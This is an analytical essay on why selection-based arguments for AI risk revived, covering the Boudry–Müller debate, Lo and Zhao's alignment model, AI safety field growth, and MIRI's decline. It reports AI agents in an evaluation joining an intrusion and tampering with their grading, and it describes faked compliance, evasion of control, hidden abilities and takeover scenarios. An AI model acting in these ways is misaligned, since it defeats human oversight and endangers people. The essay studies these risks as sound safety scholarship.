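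Boudry is also confident partly because self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine run in sandboxes, but sandboxes can fail. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or tampering with their grading. Breaking out of a sandbox is different from reproducing, but a feral system would need to do both.

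Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objected that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more of them. He allowed that irreversible catastrophes might justify an exception. This part of the exchange concerns what governments should do, not how probable the danger is, since a danger can be worth guarding against even at a probability of 1%.

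In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI has had none. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people already knew how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated more strictly. Read that way, the comparison is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't indicate how close feral AI is.

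Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, wanted regulators to be able to measure the transition. They proposed checking AI systems for five properties: creating new copies or instances without help, passing on changes, producing variation, facing selection, and having access to outside resources such as web browsers or cloud computing. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four within its own program. Because Rana and Singh counted benchmarks as a source of selection, their checklist doesn't distinguish breeding from feral evolution. It does suggest that the lack of outside access may be the main thing keeping a laboratory's breeding programme from becoming more dangerous.

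### What happens when AI needs people less

In November 2026, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao published a mathematical model that covers both kinds of evolution. In the model, lineages of AI compete, each consisting of many copies that share the same technology. A copy can either use some of its resources to do something useful for humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or put all of them into making more copies.

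From time to time a disaster, such as a flaw in shared software, hits every copy in a lineage at once. Humans then repair some copies and try to favour the aligned ones. Alignment works like insurance, since a lineage gives up some growth in normal times in exchange for a better chance of rescue. In the simplest version, in which repair is all that humans offer, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

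share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. The chance of a disaster in each AI generation is *p*, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy uses to help humans. How accurately humans direct their repairs is *s* (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance). *a* is how much the AI can repair, and *h* is how much the humans can repair.

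If there is a 2% chance of disaster and helping humans uses 10% of resources, selection favours 20% aligned behaviour when humans never make mistakes and the AI can't repair itself. At 95% human accuracy the figure is about 15%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect accuracy, alignment disappears once the AI can do about a fifth as much repair as humans can.

Rewards in normal times can change this result. Selection favours full alignment if (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal output. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Today's AI market may be close to this case, because companies earn money from systems that people find useful. That supports Boudry's optimism about breeding, if customers can tell which systems really help them.

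Control by punishment is less reliable. When humans restrict systems they judge self-serving, moderately strong penalties can favour real compliance, but very strong ones can favour faking compliance or evading control instead. This fits Müller and colleagues' warning about containment, although here people are still in charge of copying.

The restrictions stop working once copying no longer depends on human decisions. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment that people established through control then gradually erodes, unless aligned systems still get something from humans that their rivals don't. AI systems can also become less dependent on humans without any change in the technology. If the number of AI systems grows while the amount of human repair stays fixed, each copy gets less help and has less to gain from being aligned.

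In Lo and Zhao's model, what happens to humans depends on whether AI can recover from disasters without human help. If it can't, a shrinking human population leaves more AI systems unrepaired, and AI never drives humans to extinction. If it can, the outcome may depend on luck. In 1,000 simulations with the same parameter values and starting point, humans reached a path of lasting growth within ten human generations 52% of the time.

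That figure isn't a forecast, because human decline follows partly from Lo and Zhao's assumptions that self-directed AI harms humans and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. The model's conditions for lasting alignment are more useful, since people could try to measure how accurately customers reward helpful systems and how much AI still needs human help.

### What would change their minds?

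Boudry came fairly close to saying what evidence would change his mind. He wrote that in a genuinely Darwinian story, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and advantageous in the setting where selection happens. None of the experiments so far meets that standard. Vaid's agents, for example, copied one another's cheating, but the cheating stopped when they moved on to a new problem.

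Even a clear result of this kind might not change Boudry's mind. If deceptive systems spread because careless customers kept buying them, he could still call it breeding, as he does when people select systems for engagement or for attacking others. To be persuaded, he would probably have to see deceptive systems spread without people choosing them.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues named no observation that would change their minds, and argued for acting before the danger becomes obvious. But their central claim can be tested. If selecting for intelligence weakens control, more capable generations of AI should be harder to shut down and more likely to copy themselves without permission. If tests that the AIs couldn't recognise as tests showed the opposite trend over several generations, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Müller and colleagues could still reply that the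 tests had missed a rare failure.

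## Did a larger and more varied field bring the arguments in?

The dates don't fit the idea that a growing field revived selection arguments by taking in people who already thought in terms of evolution. The people who started the revival had worked on AI safety before 2023. Boudry, Müller and Szathmáry came to AI risk from other disciplines, and the biologists arrived three years after the revival began. The field grew quickly, but most of its new researchers worked on other subjects.

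### How fast the field grew

AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, by one researcher's count. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy from about 100 to 500. For the later figure, the researcher used web searches and an AI tool to find 115 organisations, then estimated the size of each from its website.

These are rough numbers. The list includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice. It gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, though a member put the number of technical safety staff at 18. It gives a Cambridge institute 25, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of them did relevant work. It also leaves out academics who study AI safety outside safety organisations. About 60% of the policy staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations that already existed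 in 2022. Either those organisations roughly tripled in size or the second count was broader, and probably both.

A second measure comes from papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers used a language model to check the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards, and it classed 2,328 as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
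|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The share is the fairer measure because the conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. The sharpest jump came in 2024, a year after Hendrycks's paper, so the surge in conference papers can't have started the revival.

How large the surge looks also depends on what counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's statistics page, *AI safety*, uses a much broader definition and counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. By that measure, American output grew by 66% over the period, while the narrower conference count grew about fortyfold. There is no agreed definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest one, under which a project belongs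 to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field talk about their own work.

### Most of the growth went elsewhere

The conference papers suggest that the new researchers did not take up selection arguments more readily than other subjects, as they should have if growth explained the revival. Only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers (1.9%) are about multi-agent safety, compared with 657 (28%) about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. About 95% of the papers date from 2023 or later, so these totals mostly describe the field after it grew.

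Multi-agent safety is a poor proxy for selection arguments. Many of those 45 papers probably aren't about which systems spread, and the model may have classified some relevant papers as policy (26 papers) or strategy (8). But even together, the three categories make up only 3.4% of the papers. The shares are similarly small in the staff list, which labels 11 of 645 technical people as working on multi-agent alignment and 10 as interdisciplinary. However, the list omits the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues.

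The field's growth could still have made the arguments more visible. A topic that stayed at 2% of the field's papers would go from one paper in 2022 to about 20 in 2026. That is enough to fill a workshop, and it would feel like a revival to someone who follows the topic.

Hendrycks called newcomers' surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Two academics quoted in the same article gave the more mundane explanation that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. If either explanation is right, social pressures did shape what the enlarged field studied, but they steered researchers toward a topic that competed with the subject of Hendrycks's 2023 paper.

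Many of the new authors also came from outside the field's institutions. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one, or 16%. The researchers who searched for these links think they missed about a tenth of them, which is far too few to explain the fall. An academic who comes to safety from mainstream machine learning may never have read Christiano or Critch, whose arguments appeared on the field's own forums.

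Newcomers could still have raised the field's average credence in selection arguments just by joining, without changing anyone else's mind. If the headcounts are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022. To raise the average by ten percentage points, they would have had to be about 16 points more confident in these arguments than the existing members, which is about three times the gap between technical and policy people in the 2020 survey. That is possible, but nobody seems to have asked the newcomers how confident they are.

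### Where the authors came from

The main authors' careers are a more direct test of whether new disciplines brought the arguments in.

| Author | Background | Earlier work on AI risk | Entered this debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Machine learning | Papers on AI safety in 2021 and 2022 | March 2023 |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy | Co-wrote a 2021 report on social risks of language models | January 2024 |
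| Jan Kulveit | Physics | Essays on AI alignment from 2018 | January 2025, with his co-authors |
| David Krueger | Machine learning | Report on existential safety with Critch, 2020 | January 2025, with Kulveit |
| David Duvenaud | Machine learning | Safety research from about 2023 | January 2025, with Kulveit |
| Maarten Boudry | Philosophy of science | Little | 2025, as a critic |
| Simon Friederich | Philosophy of physics | Paper on advanced AI and democracy, 2023 | 2025, as a critic |
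| Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry | Evolutionary biology | Little | April 2026 |
| Luc Steels | AI and the evolution of language | Co-wrote a 2017 declaration on responsible AI | April 2026 |

Hendrycks, whose paper began the revival, was a machine-learning researcher borrowing from biology. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety and published a paper on existential risk with Mantas Mazeika. The paper listed "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. Krueger's report with Critch dealt with many AI systems serving many people and came out a year before Critch's story of automated firms. Duvenaud was the closest to a newcomer among the early proponents, but he came from machine learning, as most recruits to AI safety do.

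Long-standing members also sought out people from other disciplines. Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped found PIBBSS, a fellowship that first ran in 2022 and brings people who study biological and social systems into AI safety. So at least some of the field's new variety came from an existing interest in these ideas.

The newcomers who knew most about evolution, the biologists and the philosophers, took opposite sides. Their dispute probably raised the subject's standing, because an exchange in PNAS is harder to dismiss than a discussion on a forum, but it gave outsiders much less reason to become more confident in the arguments.

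Newcomers may have mattered more as readers than as authors, so a list of prominent authors can't fully settle the question. The number of policy staff grew fastest, and someone who has spent years on industrial regulation might find a story about competing firms more natural than one about a superintelligence in a laboratory. But in the 2020 survey, policy people differed from technical people mainly by worrying more about war and misuse, which isn't the same as being more receptive to arguments about competition.

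### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh was the first of the philosophers to publish, and her argument is often grouped with gradual disempowerment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The single-takeover scenario is the usual example. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

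In the decisive route, one superintelligence can reach all the important infrastructure and, in pursuing its own goals, drives events faster than people can respond. In the accumulative route, only some systems depend on AI, local harms build on one another, and changes in the economy, politics and daily life feed back into each other.

Her illustration is set in 2035. By then, convincing fakes, hackable household devices, mass surveillance, distrust of institutions, unstable markets and lost rights have made one another worse. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, and the weakened world can't cope.

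This isn't a selection argument, because it doesn't require harmful AI systems to spread further than safe ones. The catastrophe could happen even if every system had exactly one customer. But it shares with Critch's and Kulveit's arguments the view that a catastrophe doesn't need a single decisive moment, and that may have helped them. Someone who thinks an existential catastrophe has to be sudden will dismiss a slow loss of control without looking at its cause.

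The philosopher Toby Ord does define it that way, as a single decisive event, and he could say that Kasirzadeh's cyberattack is one. But in her story the attack is fatal only because of the earlier damage, so governments could prevent the catastrophe by dealing with surveillance or fraud years before anyone plans an attack. The greater weakness is that she doesn't say where the threshold for collapse lies. Societies accumulate problems all the time, and without some idea of the threshold we can't easily say what evidence would count against her hypothesis.

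Kasirzadeh noted that a growing number of scholars were already writing about AI risk without assuming a decisive event, and cited Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper as one example. She joined that shift, but was unusual in connecting existential risk with AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in the two fields mostly stay within their own field, with only fragile links between them.

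### How ideas gain standing

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the best-known study of the AI safety community by outsiders, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety". It appeared in *First Monday*'s special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists put great weight on the distant future. Ahmed had previously studied China's social credit system, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she and her colleagues began the study.

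They looked at four places where the community does its work:

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- safety research
- prize competitions

Forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes could each raise an idea's standing. An essay on a forum can reach most of the field in a day without peer review, and a career adviser can then point students towards its subject. A forecast gives a scenario a probability that other people can cite. A prize pays people to work on a question they might otherwise have ignored.

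Ahmed said the community's funding prompted the study. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the community on a large scale through his company FTX, and some of the grants went to computer science professors who, she thought, had not looked into the ideas behind them. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had also seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. FTX went bankrupt and its fund closed in November 2022, four months before Hendrycks's paper came out. Funding remained concentrated, however. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) received thanks in 120 of the conference papers, while the next philanthropic funder had 10 mentions.

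The study is good evidence that the community has its own institutions and that they reinforce one another, but weaker evidence that they distort what people believe. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they had no comparison group, and academic fields also have career advisers, prizes and favoured funders. The special issue also had an insularity problem. Its editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to get past reviewers elsewhere.

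Selection arguments fit this account fairly well. Christiano's and Critch's versions had been on the forums for years, but posting them there was evidently not enough to spread them widely. Hendrycks had the support of an organisation, and he later included the argument in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Kulveit and colleagues published theirs at a leading conference. But interpretability passed through the same forums, training programmes and grantmakers and did far better. The channels that Ahmed and colleagues describe can spread almost any idea that influential people support, so they don't explain why selection arguments came back when they did.

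### Replies from inside the field

People inside the field agree with much of the description. *Building the field of AI safety* describes much the same infrastructure of career advisers, university groups, shared offices, events and grantmakers, and treats it as an achievement. The term "epistemic community" isn't necessarily a criticism either. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had already applied it to AI researchers, using a standard definition of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Under that definition, membership gives governments a reason to listen to someone.

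Some members defend the insularity, or at least explain it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe", so the field was partly outside academia because academia didn't want it. Speed was another reason. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought that was far too slow for work on the newest models. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the community's largest donor was paying for an article that criticised the community.)

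Others accept the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it was too insular, and four said that too many people deferred to a few leading figures. The question invited complaints, but if people in the field do defer that much, their agreement with an argument is weak evidence for it.

Deference would matter less if independent teams regularly checked the field's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none whose central claim another team had replicated or audited. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 28%, and one person did all the coding. None of the ten papers was specifically about selection, but the selection arguments of 2023 were even harder to check because they contained almost no results to replicate.

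The interviewer also found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might think. He held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, before Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in First Monday, so the disagreement wasn't a response to it.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives the critics more credit. It says that AI safety broadened in response to complaints about ideological uniformity, including those of Ahmed and colleagues, and took in subjects such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems. That may be true of the years after 2024, when gradual disempowerment gained a following, but Hendrycks's paper came out a year before the special issue. Similar complaints were already circulating and may have influenced him somewhat, though his stated reasons were competition between companies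 and the biology of selfishness.

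## Did MIRI's loss of standing make room for them?

MIRI's loss of standing probably helped selection arguments only a little. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, had lost much of its influence over research before 2022, and most of the attention went to experiments on language models. Its decline may have mattered more to people who still feared AI but no longer expected a single takeover.

### Why one superintelligence leaves little to select

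MIRI-style pessimism is the view that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky set out the case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than 40 points. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) The core of it goes like this:

1. AI won't stop at the human level. AlphaZero passed everything people knew about Go after a day or so of playing against itself.
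2. A far more capable AI with internet access could do without people. In Yudkowsky's example, it orders DNA by email, gets someone to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with tiny machines that kill everyone at the same moment.
3. Developers have to train such an AI to be safe while it is still too weak to be dangerous.
4. Its abilities then rise quickly, and several of the properties that kept it safe break at about the same time.
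5. Developers can't learn from the failure, because nobody survives it.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the case, starts with the claim that once AI can do science and engineering in general, it will probably far outperform people immediately or very soon after.

Selection has little effect in this story because it takes many generations, and there would be no second generation if the first really dangerous system killed everyone. In the earlier example, AI systems that don't ask permission leave 1.2 copies for every copy left by those that do. They would need about 12 generations to grow from 50% of the population to 90%, which is six years if a new generation arrives every six months.

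Selection also needs differences among AI systems. If nearly every superintelligence built with present methods would have values fatal to humanity, it hardly matters which of them spreads. Yudkowsky didn't expect rivalry among superintelligences to protect people either, because he thought that 20 of them with different goals would make a deal that left out humanity, perhaps after inspecting one another's code. He thought they would then act like a single agent.

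*AGI Ruin* treats competition between developers mainly as a deadline. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, so a careful company can't save anyone just by holding back. Someone who accepted this but rejected the sudden jump would still have most of what a selection argument needs: many developers, strong pressure to hurry and several years for that pressure to take effect.

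### Christiano's disagreements

Paul Christiano did drop the sudden jump from his argument. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published two weeks after Yudkowsky's list, gives 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, quite possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of staying in control if extremely powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere.

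They disagreed mostly about the years before that. Christiano argued that by the time an AI could overpower everyone with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research. He expected AI to get better at improving itself gradually, much as human researchers improve AI now, with no threshold at which everything changes. Developers could therefore learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures, even if they got only one try at the critical moment.

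This restores the two things selection needs, a population of AI systems and some time. But Christiano didn't argue that selection among those systems was the danger. Where he mentions selection in his list, he mostly presents it as reassuring, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hide their abilities and wait.

He also thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training and animal breeding a better one, because people can shape training deliberately. If people were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thought they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, these traits might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Boudry and Friederich made a similar comparison in 2025 to argue against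 Hendrycks. So MIRI's best-known critic within the field gave readers reasons to doubt both a sudden takeover and the alarming version of the selection argument.

The comments under Christiano's post suggest that much of the disagreement predated it. One reader had written a private list of objections when *AGI Ruin* came out, and was pleased that it overlapped so much with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people had worried about how others would react until Christiano went first. If so, part of MIRI's apparent loss of standing in June 2022 was existing disagreement becoming public, which could happen without anyone's beliefs changing.

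### Pope and the lesson of human evolution

MIRI's case for a sudden jump in AI abilities relies partly on human evolution. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people's goals diverged from reproduction at about the same time. Some of MIRI's supporters expect AI to take the same "sharp left turn". Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

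In his explanation, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry information forward, and natural selection adjusts those once per generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Once humans had culture, they could pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

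On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when people found a way to stop losing so much of what each brain had learned. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so an AI could not make a sudden gain by eliminating waste on that scale.

Pope still thought AI could improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expected these routes to be less abrupt, and developers could study both in advance. He also expected safety methods to keep working after such advances. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability improvements, and said he didn't expect any of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically.

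Critics disputed the biology. One pointed out that animals have many other ways to pass on what they gain during their lives, including imitation, parental teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. If evolution had already given animals such a strong capacity for imitation, it would be odd for so much of their learning to be lost. A reader objected that these ways of passing on learning are far weaker than speech, and that a beaver can't learn to build a dam from an existing one. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether the jump in human abilities began with better ways of passing on learning or with something else, such as fire or cooperation.

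*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more broadly that we would have to throw out most arguments from precedent if we rejected every precedent whose known mechanism is missing from the new case. This goes too far, because the absence of a known mechanism is a good reason to ignore a precedent. The weak point in Pope's argument is his confidence that he knows the mechanism. His argument should reduce human evolution from strong evidence for a sudden jump to weak evidence, which is still a real loss for MIRI.

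Pope's essay can't have started the revival, because he posted it on 11 April 2023, two weeks after Hendrycks's paper. It also doesn't support selection arguments, since a population of AI systems can evolve in a bad direction however smoothly each one learns. But it did contribute indirectly. In defending the relevance of human evolution, the critic who brought up the beavers suggested that the pivotal event might have been culture, a second evolutionary process in which ideas spread by being copied from brain to brain. That is close to the version of the selection argument that concerns ideas.

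Pope's essay also won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder. The prize gave his criticism a standing that most forum posts never get, and the same critic gave it as the reason for writing a long reply. The prize doesn't show that the biology is right, though readers who deferred to the funder might well have thought it did.

### When did MIRI lose its influence?

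MIRI's share of the field's work had been shrinking for years by 2022. One researcher compiled 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, the category that includes MIRI's mathematical study of idealised agents, made up 67% of the events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researcher warned that the counts reflect how much was collected rather than how much happened, and the collection covers recent years in far more detail. The first period contains only nine events, so its 67% represents six events. The category also includes philosophy at Oxford, forecasting and research on learning human values, so MIRI's own share was smaller throughout.

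Work on foundations and strategy led until about 2016, and technical work on real models dominated from about 2020. Events in MIRI's speciality became rare after 2021, apart from one in 2024, when MIRI changed its mission. This fits the 2020 survey, in which most researchers said they had already lowered their estimate for a single takeover. By the time Hendrycks published his paper, MIRI's view had little support left to lose among researchers.

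MIRI's own research was also struggling by then. An employee later wrote that an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had come to essentially nothing. MIRI scaled back its alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to staff becoming more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI for a very long time. By May, MIRI's stated goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

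MIRI left technical research but kept its argument, and its people had become more confident of the danger, even though the move looks like a defeat in a chart of the field's research. MIRI announced the move nine months after Hendrycks's paper, when the revival had already begun. It could still have made some room for *Gradual Disempowerment* a year later.

### How much of this was evidence?

If MIRI lost standing because of what people learned from language models, then that evidence partly caused both its decline and any benefit selection arguments got from the decline.

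Some of MIRI's expectations held up poorly. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano also thought that five years of progress in language models had been significant evidence about whether AI trained to imitate human thought could compete with other kinds by the time AI transforms the world. He now put the chances at roughly 50-50, while Yudkowsky was fairly sure that powerful AI couldn't be built that way.

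Later models behaved better than many people had feared. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that, on several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* praised the essay as a step towards reconciling the stark pessimism of Yudkowsky's list with the features of current AI that make people cautiously optimistic.

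Yudkowsky had an answer to this in *AGI Ruin*, however. He argued that many alignment problems won't appear until a system is dangerous, and that a capable enough AI could pretend to be aligned. Someone who believed that in 2022 would have expected weaker models to be fairly well behaved, so their good behaviour should have changed her view only slightly. This protects the argument from refutation, but it also means MIRI can't claim much support from the absence of a disaster, or give sceptics many ways to check it.

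The evidence about speed is better, because MIRI and Christiano expected different things. Several companies have improved their models over a period of years, and no system has jumped from below human ability to world domination in days or weeks. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a commenter judged that Christiano's predictions had been more accurate than Yudkowsky's, but not by a huge margin. Christiano had apparently lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter had also spoken to him a few days earlier and reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. If the report is accurate, MIRI's leading critic had come to think that a fast takeoff, as MIRI expected, was more likely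 than not, at least by that measure.

MIRI also lost credibility because it had long doubted neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book for *Asterisk*, complained that the technology had changed completely while MIRI's core story had stayed the same. A MIRI employee replied that the kind of AI had never been crucial to that story. We can be confident, for example, that a strong chess program will beat us even if we can't predict its moves, but we also know that it is trying to beat us. The dispute is over whether an AI trained on human writing would want to beat us, which may well depend on how it is built.

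### Ngo's account

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a much less flattering explanation in *What just happened?*, a retrospective series on alignment research. He agrees that events vindicated Christiano's case for a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. But he thinks money, prestige and closeness to power were much of the reason the field turned towards practical work on real models.

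According to Ngo, the turn began around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. Christiano argued that researchers could usefully study how to align AI built with ordinary deep learning, and then joined OpenAI to work on it. People took the success of his predictions as support for OpenAI's research and strategy. That was a mistake, since being right about how fast AI will improve doesn't show that a company's plan is good.

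The work then became hard to tell apart from ordinary product development. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became part of ChatGPT. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Some justified faster progress by arguing that it would use up the easy gains and so slow later progress. Ngo objects that people made this argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back, an assumption that fails if they speed up everything.

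His best evidence about motives comes from his own behavior. When he reread an old forum post critical of the field's relationship with OpenAI, he found he had voted strongly against it, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating the company. His inference about other people is weaker. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models and then trained them on human feedback, which he takes as significant evidence that their safety arguments were insincere. But they would have done the same if they had sincerely believed the arguments and the method worked. A commenter on the series offered the simpler explanation that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it.

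Ngo's account is compatible with the evidence about language models. Researchers could have had good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover but stopped worrying about their employers for bad ones. Hiring may also have shifted the balance of opinion. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* divides the field into two camps and places most safety staff in industry on Christiano's side. That camp would have grown as companies hired more safety staff, even if nobody had switched.

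Ngo also doubts that the field has learned from its mistakes. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he lists four current strategies that he thinks repeat them, including trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI. On his reading, MIRI's loss of influence did not show that the field had found a better theory of the danger. This matters for selection arguments because a community that had stopped criticising AI companies was less likely to take an interest in how competition was affecting them.

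### Free attention or a worry without an argument?

MIRI's decline could have helped selection arguments return in two ways. It could have freed attention for other subjects, or left people still worried about AI risk but no longer convinced by any argument for it.

The first explanation, that MIRI's decline freed up attention for selection arguments, doesn't fit where the attention went. *Have we already lost?* describes the field's main approaches by 2024 as investing heavily in Anthropic, testing models for dangerous abilities, developing techniques that work on current systems, and exploring interpretability. Competition among AI systems isn't on that list. The conference papers show a similar pattern, with far more on interpretability than on multi-agent safety. If MIRI vacated any space, these larger subjects took most of it. Attention was also growing so fast after ChatGPT that others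 could get a hearing without MIRI losing its own.

The second explanation has more support. Hendrycks offered an alternative for people who no longer expected one laboratory's AI to decide everything, and people had been looking for one before 2022. When Christiano published *What failure looks like* in 2019, Vox wrote in its headline about the piece that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator* but would be "creepier". One researcher thought that both Christiano and Vox had wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios, and that Vox had therefore played down the violent parts of Christiano's story.

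The same researcher predicted that people would use gradual disempowerment in this way too. Someone uncomfortable with talk of an AI takeover could adopt the gentler-sounding idea and still count as part of the AI safety community. This prediction almost exactly matches the second route, though the researcher offered it as a warning about the future. When a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that the prediction didn't match his experience so far, the researcher mostly agreed, and said that the people then working on the idea were sincere and that many of them already believed in takeover.

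That concession counts against the second route as an explanation of the early revival. If the first people to take up gradual disempowerment still feared a takeover, they were adding a new worry to the old one. The author also described an odd coalition that preferred not to think about the problem. Some of Yudkowsky's firmest supporters thought it distracted from the near-certainty of death, while optimists at AI companies thought it distracted from helping the right company win. Since people at both ends of the old argument resisted the new one, its supporters had to come from in between.

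### MIRI's return

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which took MIRI's argument to a far larger public than any forum post could reach. A year later, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. If selection arguments had spread because MIRI lost standing, they should have declined when MIRI became prominent again.

Selection arguments did not fade after MIRI's book came out. The biologists' paper in PNAS, the exchange with Boudry about it, the first formal models, and Lo and Zhao's economics work all appeared in 2026. This is moderate evidence against the idea that selection arguments and MIRI's view compete for a fixed amount of attention. It isn't stronger because some of these papers were probably under way before the book came out. Total interest in AI risk also rose, so selection arguments could have gained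 readers while receiving a smaller share of the attention, which nobody seems to have measured.

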